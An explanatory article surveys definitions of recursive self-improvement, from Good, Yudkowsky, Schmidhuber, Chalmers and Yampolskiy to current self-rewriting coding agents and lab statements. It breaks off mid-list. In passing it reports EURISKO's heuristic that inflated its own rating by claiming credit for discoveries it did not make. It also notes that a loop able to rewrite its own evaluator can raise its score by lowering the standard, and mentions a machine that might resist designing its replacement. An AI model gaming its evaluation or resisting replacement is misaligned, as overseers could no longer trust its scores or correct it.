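# When an AI system counts as recursively self-improving: the criteria and the evidence

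## What a self-improvement loop is, and the three claims made about it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system makes itself better and so becomes better at making further improvements. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. The idea remained mostly theoretical for decades, but since about 2023 researchers have built programs that do something like it on a small scale. They take a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and code), add software that lets it act on a computer, and have the resulting system modify its own source code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on self-improving systems from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 74% date from 2026, although the search method favors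 recent work.

The makers of these programs often call them recursively self-improving. That can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the system improves itself, that it gets better at improving itself, or that its improvements lead to further improvements fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

### The parts of a self-rewriting agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the software carries out the action and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer.

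The trained model inside the loop is the base model. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, store what it has learned. Everything around the model is the scaffold, which many authors call the harness: the written instructions (prompts), the tools for searching and editing files, any memory that carries over between tasks, and the control code that determines what happens next. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. An agent can change in either part. Changing θ means more training, which is slow and expensive. Changing Σ means editing text files, and anyone can undo the edits.

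Most self-rewriting agents change only Σ, which can be enough for a large effect. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a coding agent edit its own code for 80 rounds while the base model stayed the same. The initial agent solved 20% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of test tasks built from real problems in open-source Python projects. The best agent at the end solved 50%.

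In the loop, the task agent works on the tasks that produce the score, and the improver proposes changes to the system. These can be separate programs or one program doing both jobs. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a single agent, SICA, that solves benchmark problems and edits its own codebase. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two roles distinct but puts both in one editable program, so the improver can rewrite itself.

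The last role is the evaluator, which decides which changes are kept. It is usually a benchmark score, but it could be a person or a model acting as judge. It does not have to measure ability. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that writes several variants of an agent, merges the compatible parts into one new version, and accepts that version if it compiles, loads and passes a few operating checks. On 60 tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% and 88.3% for two methods guided by task scores. When the researchers removed the validity checks on the variants, performance collapsed, so even this loop needed a way to reject broken edits.

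### One cycle, with invented numbers

Suppose a team builds a coding agent to fix bugs, using a base model that never changes. The team has 100 bug reports, each with hidden tests that pass only if the fix is right. Version 0 of the agent fixes 40 of the bugs.

The team now starts the loop. The improver is version 0 itself, which receives its own source code, the logs of its 60 failures, and an instruction to find one weakness and repair it. In 25 of the failed runs, the agent never opened the file that contained the bug, because its search tool matches only file names and a search for the text of an error message returns nothing. The improver rewrites the tool to look inside files and return the matching lines. The base model and the prompts are unchanged, and perhaps forty lines of code differ. This is version 1, which is only a candidate for now.

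Next the evaluator runs the candidate, version 1, on the 100 bug reports, and version 1 solves 48. It solves 11 that version 0 missed but fails on 3 that version 0 solved, because the longer search results sometimes bury the useful line. The team keeps any change that raises the score, so version 1 replaces version 0 and the next cycle starts from there. If the score had dropped to 38, the team would have kept version 0.

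*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule, accept the change or keep the old version, as the general form of a cycle. It also stresses the distinction between changing the agent, as the new search tool does, and changing the software the agent works on, as a bug repair does. The two are easy to confuse because the agent and the software are both code. An agent could repair thousands of bugs, revising each patch until the tests pass, without changing itself.

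Real systems have made edits like the invented one. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with a tool that could only show or overwrite whole files, and swapped it for one that can show selected lines and replace selected strings. At its ninth iteration, SICA wrote itself a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. Its score on a test of that skill rose from 0.33 to 0.40, and its score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 0.27 to 0.47. Four iterations later the SWE-bench score was back at 0.27, and one iteration after that it was 0.53. With only 50 tasks, and a model whose answers vary from run to run, it is hard to know how much of any one jump the edit caused.

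### The three claims, applied to the same agent

**Self-improvement.** Version 1 solves 48 bug reports where version 0 solved 40, and the change stays in its code. If version 1 also does better on held-out tasks, meaning bug reports that weren't used to choose the edit, the agent has improved itself at fixing bugs. Version 1 may still be no better than version 0 at rewriting agents.

The claim of **recursive self-improvement** is that version 1 makes better edits than version 0 would have made. A rising score does not establish this. The team could run ten more cycles and raise the score to 55 with an improver no better than the one it started with, just as a programmer of constant skill can improve the same program ten times in a row.

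A swap test shows whether the new search tool made the agent better at improving agents or only better at fixing bugs. The team gives versions 0 and 1 the same starting agent, say a copy of version 1, and the same budget, say 20 attempted edits. It then uses fresh bug reports to compare the best agent each version produces. If version 0's best agent solves 50 and version 1's solves 56, the tool made the agent better at improving agents. If both solve 50, the tool only made it better at fixing bugs.

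Either result is believable. Editing an agent is itself a coding task, so a tool that helps with other people's code ought to help with the agent's own. Zhang and colleagues call this a key assumption of the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the agent's own source might be only twenty files, so finding the right one is easy. The hard part is deciding which weakness to fix, and a search tool may do little to help with that. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a handwritten procedure that the agent cannot change produces the instruction for each edit. *Hyperagents*, whose lead author also co-led the earlier paper, treats this as a bottleneck. It uses poetry as an example of where the assumption fails, since an agent that gets better at writing poems has not necessarily become better at editing its own code.

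**Explosive self-improvement.** Suppose version 1 passes the swap test, and so do its successors. The gains could still go either way. Here are two possible histories of the same agent, counting bug reports solved out of 100:

| After cycle | Gains shrink | Gains grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 48 (+8) | 48 (+8) |
| 2 | 52 (+4) | 60 (+12) |
| 3 | 54 (+2) | 78 (+18) |

The agent whose gains shrink may well be recursive. Version 3 could be a far better improver than version 0 and still find less to improve, because the easy repairs are gone and the remaining failures need something no search tool supplies, such as a more capable base model. Only the growing column fits the explosive claim, and only if each cycle costs about the same. If the team doubled its spending on computing every round, that might explain the acceleration. Another step at the growing column's rate would take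 the agent's score to 105 out of 100, so a test for explosive growth needs a measure without a ceiling.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same comparison for AI development as a whole, between how strongly each gain in research ability feeds back into research and how quickly further progress gets harder. In this model, fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. A laboratory that keeps buying computers can advance quickly with no amplifying loop, and an amplifying loop can begin so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. Zhang and colleagues, who build self-rewriting agents, state in *Hyperagents* that their results, which come from fixed benchmarks and an unchanging base model, do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

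### Where the system ends

Whether a system improves *itself* depends on what counts as the system, which people define in at least three ways. The narrowest definition includes only the scaffold. A wider one includes both the scaffold and the base model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) uses this definition, treating a self-improving system as a pair of frozen weights and changeable code, and adds that frozen weights are not enough to prove that improvement must level off. The widest definition includes a whole laboratory. Burtsev uses this one, describing recursive self-improvement as a property of an AI research system that may include human researchers, computing infrastructure and the procedures for testing new models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea similarly, as a feedback process in technological development that does not require one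 program to rewrite its own code.

Whether a gain counts as self-improvement can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose the company that supplies the base model releases a better one, the team plugs it in, and the score rises from 48 to 65. If the system is only the scaffold, the gain came from outside and is not self-improvement. If the system includes the company, whose engineers used the same coding agent to build the new model, the gain is part of the loop. Likewise, an engineer who picks the best of ten proposed edits is outside the agent but part of the laboratory. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks that any claim of autonomous recursive improvement state how much humans were involved and where.

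Unless the text names another boundary, the sections below use the one drawn by each agent's developers. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the boundary encloses the agent's codebase. It excludes the process that stores past versions and selects which to modify next, and the agent cannot change that process.

### Six conditions, and why the label matters

Testing the three claims comes down to six conditions:

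1. A lasting change: the edit stays in the agent and affects later tasks, as the new search tool does and a corrected answer to one bug report does not.
2. A real gain: the changed agent beats the old one on equal terms, on tasks that had no influence on which change survived.
3. A better improver: the later version produces better edits than the earlier one from the same start and with the same budget.
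4. General gains: the improvement carries over to other kinds of work, and is not a knack for the hundred bug reports that shaped it.
5. Independence from human selection: the loop, without a person steering it, settles which changes to try and which to keep.
6. Returns per cycle: the gain that each cycle adds for a given cost holds up or grows as the cycles go on.

An AI system improves itself when it makes a lasting change to itself that produces a real gain. The improvement is recursive if the change also makes the system better at improving itself, and whether it could become explosive depends on the returns from each cycle. Authors disagree about whether the gains must be general and whether the system must work independently of people, but both affect how much a positive result matters.

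These distinctions matter because people use "recursive self-improvement" to describe very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) studies how a coding agent can choose among proposed edits to its scaffold before running them. The method returned an agent that solved 87.0% of held-out programming problems, against 84.2% for a simpler version that ignored the content of the edits. This 2.8-point gain is a useful result about search, but the same phrase also describes a machine that designs its successor. Companies use the phrase too. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI has opened a laboratory named for it.

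The forum post *recursive self improvement is three different things* argues that the term covers better scaffolding around a fixed model, AI that speeds up AI research, and a model that redesigns its own internals, each with its own bottlenecks. It says that engineering effort limits scaffolding, while computing power, data and testing time limit research. A commenter objected that the research limits apply to scaffolding as well, which seems right for any loop that has to supply the resources for its own evaluations. Still, the practical stakes of the research loop are much larger. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, say they study recursive self-improvement to forecast capabilities, and in particular whether to expect them to accelerate. If a coding agent acquires a better search tool, that matters to the forecast only if the tool also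 makes the agent better at making further improvements, and if the gains continue beyond a few cycles.

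## Definitions from Good in 1965 to Chalmers in 2010

Most of the six conditions go back to arguments made before self-rewriting language-model agents existed. These arguments differ on what has to improve: machines in general, one program's code, or a series of systems that each build the next.

### Good and machines that design machines

Good published the idea several times. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he described how engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for slightly more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate the last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to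 design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
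4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make, as long as it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

In Good's 1965 argument, one machine designs another and can itself stay unchanged, so no step involves a program editing its own source code. Good had considered self-modification in 1962, because a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement. He suggested that people could instead let it "improve itself, for example, by becoming larger."

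The definition in step 1 compares the machine only with people. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and better designs exist than people could ever find, then a machine that is a better designer than any person can presumably build something better than itself. That gives one improvement, but nothing in the definition ensures that the next machine, though "better" in some sense, is a better designer than its predecessor. Good went from step 3 to step 4 without defending the assumption that it is.

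### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute, described the improvement loop as happening within a single system. He called a starting program that could raise itself to much higher ability a "seed AI". According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), he defined recursive self-improvement in his 2001 and 2007 papers as improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as distinct from improvement in its task performance.

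Yudkowsky also based the distinction on how a system's components are connected. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys his terms. In "non-recursive optimization", one component optimizes another. For example, a genetic algorithm breeds better and better candidate solutions while the breeding procedure stays the same. In a "cycle", one optimization leads to another, which in turn benefits the first.

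The two criteria can give different answers. A program may have full access to its own improver and edit it many times without making it any better, in which case it has the structure of a recursive system but no growth in capacity. A developer can check the structure by reading the code, but needs something like a swap test to establish the growth. Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns as a further question, and named the possible trajectories "fizzle", "combust" and "explode".

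### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave self-improvement a strict mathematical form. He described a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it proves that the rewrite is worth making.

The program runs two processes side by side. A problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be mediocre at first. A proof searcher works from a list of axioms, which describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function (usually expected future reward, with the cost of computing taken into account). The searcher generates candidate programs, each called a *switchprog*, together with attempted proofs about them. It acts only when a proof ends in this statement:

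**expected utility of running *switchprog* now > expected utility of leaving the code alone and continuing to search**

The right-hand side covers every better rewrite the searcher might find later, so a successful proof shows that making this change now is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber calls the result globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial searcher. The proof must also account for the change's effect on later ones. A rewrite that speeds up the problem solver today but damages the proof searcher would fail if the lost future rewrites were worth more than the added speed.

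Once it has the proof, the machine may replace its problem solver, its proof searcher or its axioms. It may change its utility function only if the new one is better under the old one. Schmidhuber also allows it to rebuild its hardware. A machine with a lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building a faster computer.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. One obstacle is that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements that it cannot prove. A bigger practical problem is how long the search takes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If the language has *K* instructions and the right program is *l* instructions long, the search can take around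 *K^l* times as long as running that program alone. If, for illustration, *K* were 50 and *l* were 20, the factor would be about 10³⁴. A computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would then search for roughly 300 million years for each step that the right program needs.

Better axioms would shorten the search for proofs, and Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems designers should supply in advance. He notes that some proofs should be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a moment's work. Finding axioms that cover the invented coding agent from the previous section seems much harder, because its new search tool helps only if a language model with billions of weights makes good use of the results on bug reports that nobody has written yet.

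Schmidhuber's group had already built practical learners that relied on measurement instead of proof. Their success-story algorithm undid any self-modification that had not led to a lasting acceleration in reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, also measures its rewrites, using benchmarks.

### Chalmers: from one improvement to a series

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to name the premise they denied. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

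- **Equivalence:** there will be AI.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Each premise assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning disasters, shortages or decisions that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. To support the equivalence premise, Chalmers argues that people will be able to emulate a brain, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

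Chalmers's extension premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably qualify. Brain emulation on its own does not, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Extension only has to work once, and the improvement can be small.

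The argument for amplification uses a series of systems. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be whoever created it, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later AIₙ₊₁ is a system created by AIₙ that is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. If every AIₙ produces an AIₙ₊₁, the sequence eventually reaches AI++.

The argument depends on that "if", which is also where Good's argument had its gap. Chalmers supports it with the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and lists ways it could fail. There might be a ceiling on intelligence not far above us, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or the returns might diminish, so that a 10% increase in intelligence yields a 5% increase in the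 next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

A calculation for that last case shows how much the argument depends on the thesis. If the first generation gains 10% in intelligence and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain over infinitely many generations is about 21%. If every generation gains 10%, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The first step is the same in both cases, as it was in the two histories of the invented coding agent.

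The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection in one of 26 responses to the article. He held that the argument was unsound because a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that the definitions rule out such a series, since each step must be at least δ. That is logically correct, but if real gains shrink below δ, then at some point no AIₙ₊₁ exists and the amplification argument fails there. McDermott's objection works better as a reason to doubt the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers accepts that a critic could question the thesis on those grounds.

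Chalmers has little evidence for the thesis. His main example is that small differences in design ability among people produce large differences in what they design. Turing gave us the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But this example compares two people facing the same problems at the same time, whereas the thesis concerns successive generations of designers, each starting after the previous one has made the easier improvements. Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the thesis.

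Chalmers also reports a parody by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that the limits of pupils' brains might make the returns to teaching diminish, and that AI design may have no such limit. That is plausible, but it is a claim about AI design that Good's reasoning alone does not establish.

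Critics who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable quantity get a second version of the argument. Let *G* be any measurable capacity, such as programming ability, and let *G′(x)* be the highest level of *G* in any system that *x* is able to create. Then *G* is self-amplifying, starting from *x*, when two things hold:

- *G′(x) > G(x)*, so *x* can create a system better than itself.
- Among the systems descended from *x*, a given proportional increase in *G* brings at least the same proportional increase in *G′*.

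The swap test compares something close to *G′* for two versions of an agent, but a test with a fixed budget measures only what each version created, which may be less than it was able to create. Chalmers notes that the process could, in principle, begin with a system much less intelligent than a human, if that system could improve itself or design better successors. He cites the Gödel machine as a theoretical example.

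### Yampolskiy's three levels

In his 2015 survey, Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted software by what its changes to itself achieve:

- **Self-modification** changes the code without improving it. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves so that detection software won't recognize them.
- **Self-improvement** tunes a program's performance while leaving its basic algorithm much the same. The easy gains come first, and then returns diminish.
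- **Recursive self-improvement** produces versions that are better than the original at optimizing future versions. It can replace the original algorithm with a different approach, more than once.

His example of a loop that levels off is a program that optimizes other programs for speed, applied to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, with the gains from later passes approaching zero. He also excludes purchases such as additional memory, which makes almost any system perform better without making it better at improving itself. Engineering a faster kind of memory, however, could count.

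Yampolskiy is less consistent about returns. In one passage a system only has to get "better at getting better", but in another a truly recursive system should escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time, which makes explosive improvement part of the definition. Under the stricter wording, the hypothetical coding agent with shrinking gains would not count as recursive. He later leaves open whether the number of improvements has an upper bound.

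Yampolskiy also separates direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications, from an indirect kind that includes teams of people and AI systems. He calls the last two levels weak and strong *self-improvement*. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call them "weak RSI" and "strong RSI", and place virtually all current language-model agents in the weak category, which is not recursive in Yampolskiy's terms.

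### EURISKO, a program that edited its own rules

Yampolskiy wrote that no working recursively self-improving software was known to exist. The best early candidate, EURISKO, was already more than thirty years old. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote it after AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. AM became less productive as it moved away from the concepts for which Lenat had written the heuristics. EURISKO could write new ones. It stored heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify other heuristics, or itself.

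EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game about fleets of spaceships. Lenat used it to design a fleet that won a national tournament in 1981, and another that won in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. But he reviewed its results between runs and discarded the bad ones, and he credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. Schmidhuber, citing Lenat's work from this period, described Lenat's self-modifying learner as "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous".

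One of the program's heuristics also raised its own rating by finding valuable new discoveries and adding its name to the list of their creators, although it had contributed nothing. More importantly, the gains did not build on one another for long. Lenat came to think that such programs lacked the general knowledge needed to keep improving, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

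EURISKO has the structure of Yudkowsky's recursive case, since its heuristics were both the improver and the thing improved. It fits Yampolskiy's definition of self-improvement, with human help that he would call indirect. It falls well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine and of Chalmers's sustained series, and it rated its rules by estimated worth, whereas a Gödel machine requires a proof. It is unclear whether EURISKO became better at improving its heuristics. Lenat's reports are almost the only evidence, and they describe useful new heuristics but include no controlled comparison of how well the old and new sets produced improvements.

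The table lists what each author requires for the full process, whether that is Good's explosion, Yudkowsky's seed AI, the Gödel machine, Chalmers's series or Yampolskiy's recursive level.

| Author | Lasting change to itself | Real gain | Better improver | General gains | Independence from people | Returns per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No, a new machine will do | Yes | Assumed | Yes, all intellectual activities | Yes, after the first machine | Assumed to be explosive |
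| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes, the defining condition | Not part of the definition | Yes, the system optimizes itself | Left open |
| Schmidhuber | Yes | Yes, proved beforehand | Not for every rewrite | No, any utility function will do | Yes, once running | No minimum |
| Chalmers | No, a successor will do | Yes, at least δ | Yes, through the proportionality thesis | No, one self-amplifying capacity can start it | Yes, after the first AI+ | At least δ per step, for enough steps |
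| Yampolskiy | Yes, to the source code | Yes | Yes | Yes, for general-purpose software | Only for the direct kind | Non-diminishing in his strictest wording |

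## How researchers and laboratories define the term now

Leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Associated Press reporters Huamani and Ortutay found that some companies count any AI contribution to improving models, while others require AI to do the work fully autonomously (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times, September 2026). Researchers' definitions span the same range, with many falling somewhere in between. *AI4AI Survey* (2026), which draws on hundreds of studies, describes a literature so fragmented that it is difficult to tell how much progress anyone has made.

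The definitions in use fall into three groups:

- A **loose** definition counts any contribution that AI makes to the development of AI.
- A **middle** definition requires a system to change, or to improve, the means by which it improves itself.
- A **strict** definition requires the whole loop to run without people.

### Loose: AI helps to build AI

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In March 2026, Elon Musk said of the Grok models made by his company xAI that "every successive model is built by the one before it," but added that people were still involved.

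*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes a pathway that begins when AI helps to speed up AI research and extends to systems "autonomously improving their own capabilities". This covers everything from assistants that save researchers time to systems that work without researchers. Genewein and colleagues think a mild form, in which AI selects or writes training data for later models, is "plausibly already happening".

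The best reason for such a wide definition is that AI can speed up research gradually. If better models make researchers faster, and faster researchers make better models, a feedback loop exists even while people still do much of the work. Genewein and colleagues expect the effects to be largest when AI research is fully automated, but to begin earlier. A forecaster who waited for full automation would miss the early acceleration.

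Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a loose definition, based on a technology's contribution to its own improvement, "could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity". Machinists, for example, use lathes to make parts for better lathes. The hypothetical coding agent would qualify before it had edited any of its own code if one of its bug repairs went into a library that the base model's developer uses for training. So under a loose definition, the claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is true but not very informative.

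The loose sense can also make a laboratory seem to have changed its mind. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". Axios called this process recursive self-improvement. A month later Anthropic published an essay that kept the term for something much more demanding and said of it, "We are not there yet." Both statements can be true because they use the term in different senses.

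### Middle: the improver changes, or gets better

Definitions in the middle group focus on the improver. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarize the idea in the subtitle of *A Survey on AI for AI*, "when the improver becomes the improvee".

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, define recursive self-improvement by what the system helps to improve, namely "the mechanisms that govern its future capabilities". They distinguish three forms of improvement, which are easy to see in a coding agent:

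- **Local improvement** changes behavior within one episode and keeps nothing. The agent revises a patch until the tests pass.
- **Persistent system adaptation** carries the change into later work. The agent saves a new search tool and uses it on the next bug report.
- **Recursive development** modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future changes. The agent rewrites the instructions it follows when it looks for its own weaknesses.

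A single edit can be hard to classify, because in many agents the program that fixes bugs also edits the agent. Gong and colleagues do not consider SICA's benchmark gains enough to call it recursive. In their view, whether it is recursive depends on how its changes affect its later update procedures.

They also separate three properties that people often treat as one: how long a change lasts, how much of the system can change, and how far the loop runs without outside intervention. One can increase without the others. For example, one agent might be free to rewrite its entire improver but need a person to approve every edit, while another might run unattended for months but change only its notes.

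Other recent surveys use nearly the same criterion. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers systems that learn while in use, and distinguishes recursive ones from those that update their memory or skills under a fixed rule. The distinction depends on "whether a retained modification changes how the next improvement is produced". *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and "uses the revised system in subsequent execution and improvement".

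None of this wording requires the improver to get better. An agent could rewrite its improver, make it worse, and keep using it. The second survey describes a better improver as a possibility that makes the process appealing, not as a condition. Yudkowsky's two criteria differed in the same way.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and other physical AI systems, uses "self-evolution" for changes that a system generates from experience and retains. For recursive self-improvement, it adds "revision of the improver." It separates three claims, each with its own evidence: capability gain, meaning that the robot performs better; mechanistic recursion, meaning that later learning uses a part of the process that the system itself revised; and improver gain, meaning that the revised process produces better improvements. A robot that has learned to grasp cups shows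 capability gain. If it has also rewritten its practice routine and still uses the new version, it shows mechanistic recursion. Showing improver gain requires comparing the old and new routines.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets a higher bar. In its framework an improver takes a history of failures and writes a procedure for teaching the learner to avoid them, and it gathers knowledge about repairs as it goes. Recursion then has two links:

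1. **R1:** the improver with its acquired repair knowledge must beat the earlier improver on new failures, which neither has learned from.
2. **R2:** the updated improver must be able to improve itself. Researchers let it revise itself once with the acquired knowledge and once with that knowledge frozen. The successor made with the knowledge has to beat both the other successor and the improver that produced it.

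The swap test on the coding agent resembles R1. An agent could pass R1 and still fail R2, because knowing more about repairing other things does not guarantee that it will repair itself better. Most middle definitions do not require R2.

Researchers can test a middle definition on systems that exist today. They can check whether version 1 writes better edits than version 0, regardless of whether an engineer started the run. The definition also excludes the lathe, which helps to make better lathes without changing how anyone designs them.

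A positive result under the middle definitions may be trivial. An agent that became two minutes faster at each edit would count as a better improver, even if it made no further gains. The result also depends heavily on what a developer calls the improver. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each modified agent goes on to write the next modification, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* treats as the key step beyond keeping a solution or a memory. But if the improver is the fixed procedure that produces the instruction for each edit, it never changed.

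### Strict: a closed loop without people

*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that Anthropic published in June 2026, gives the best-known strict definition: an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It describes five stages of AI development at the company. At first people wrote everything themselves. They then used chatbots for short pieces of code, and later coding agents that could edit whole files. Today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "Closing the loop", is dated "20XX?". Anthropic says that AI mainly lacks judgment about which goals to pursue. Other companies' reports of growing autonomy also describe work under human direction.

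Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and creating a better one, "which in turn designs and creates an even better one". At an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, he joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with it. The group soon realized that its members needed to be clearer about what they meant. One question is whether the term applies when people still do some of the steps but AI makes the whole process much faster, which Conitzer remarks "already seems true today". Another is whether it applies when people only supply hardware or approve each proposal. He worries that they might approve things they no longer understand because the AI argues that they are safe. Their involvement would then be only nominal, so even a strict definition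 needs a rule for how much human involvement rules out recursive self-improvement.

Conitzer also tried a small experiment that shows why autonomy is not enough. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so from a single prompt, with no further help, and later found ways to improve the result. But the new model was far less capable than the system that had trained it, so by his definition the chain never started.

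Chen and colleagues add a requirement that Anthropic's definition lacks. Their survey contrasts two kinds of process:

- **Bounded self-refinement** improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. It converges, and researchers can measure it.
- **Open-ended recursive self-improvement** changes the system and also "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself, with no fixed external anchor".

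The survey also classifies loops by who validates a change. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, an automatic signal scores changes and a person audits the outcomes. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements with no human review. The survey calls closed loops open-ended only if they also modify their own evaluators, and it classes nearly all the papers it covers as bounded.

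By this standard, the hypothetical coding agent is bounded, however good it becomes at editing itself, because the hidden tests for its 100 bug reports stay fixed. It would move toward the open-ended kind if it could also rewrite the tests without anyone checking them. A system that trained its own successors without help, and judged them all on one fixed set of benchmarks, would meet Anthropic's criterion but not that of Chen and colleagues.

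Chen and colleagues say that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. This creates a problem for the open-ended definition, because a system that can rewrite its evaluator can raise its score by lowering the standard. This is more direct than what EURISKO's credit-claiming rule did. The loop's own scores therefore can't show whether such a system has improved. An observer could still find out, but only with a separate test that the system can't change.

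Strict definitions stay closest to the worry people have had since I. J. Good, that humans will no longer limit the pace of progress. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that the important point is that development speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people do. In the fully recursive future that Anthropic describes, the supply of computing power largely sets the pace. A strict definition also gives governments and companies a recognizable threshold to watch for, even if people dispute exactly where it lies.

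The drawback of this definition is that no existing system qualifies, and much of what matters could happen before any does. Anthropic describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI development becomes substantially automated while people still set directions and judge results, or AI systems build their own successors. It thinks the second is the likely course, and expects "compounding acceleration" there even if Claude never becomes good at choosing research problems. By Anthropic's own definition, all of that acceleration would happen without recursive self-improvement. Perhaps for this reason, both Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes refer to "full" recursive self-improvement, which suggests that a partial kind exists.

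Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress can still slow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. They set the disputed term aside and use four narrower ones:

- **Feedback loops:** a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. AI has had these for a long time.
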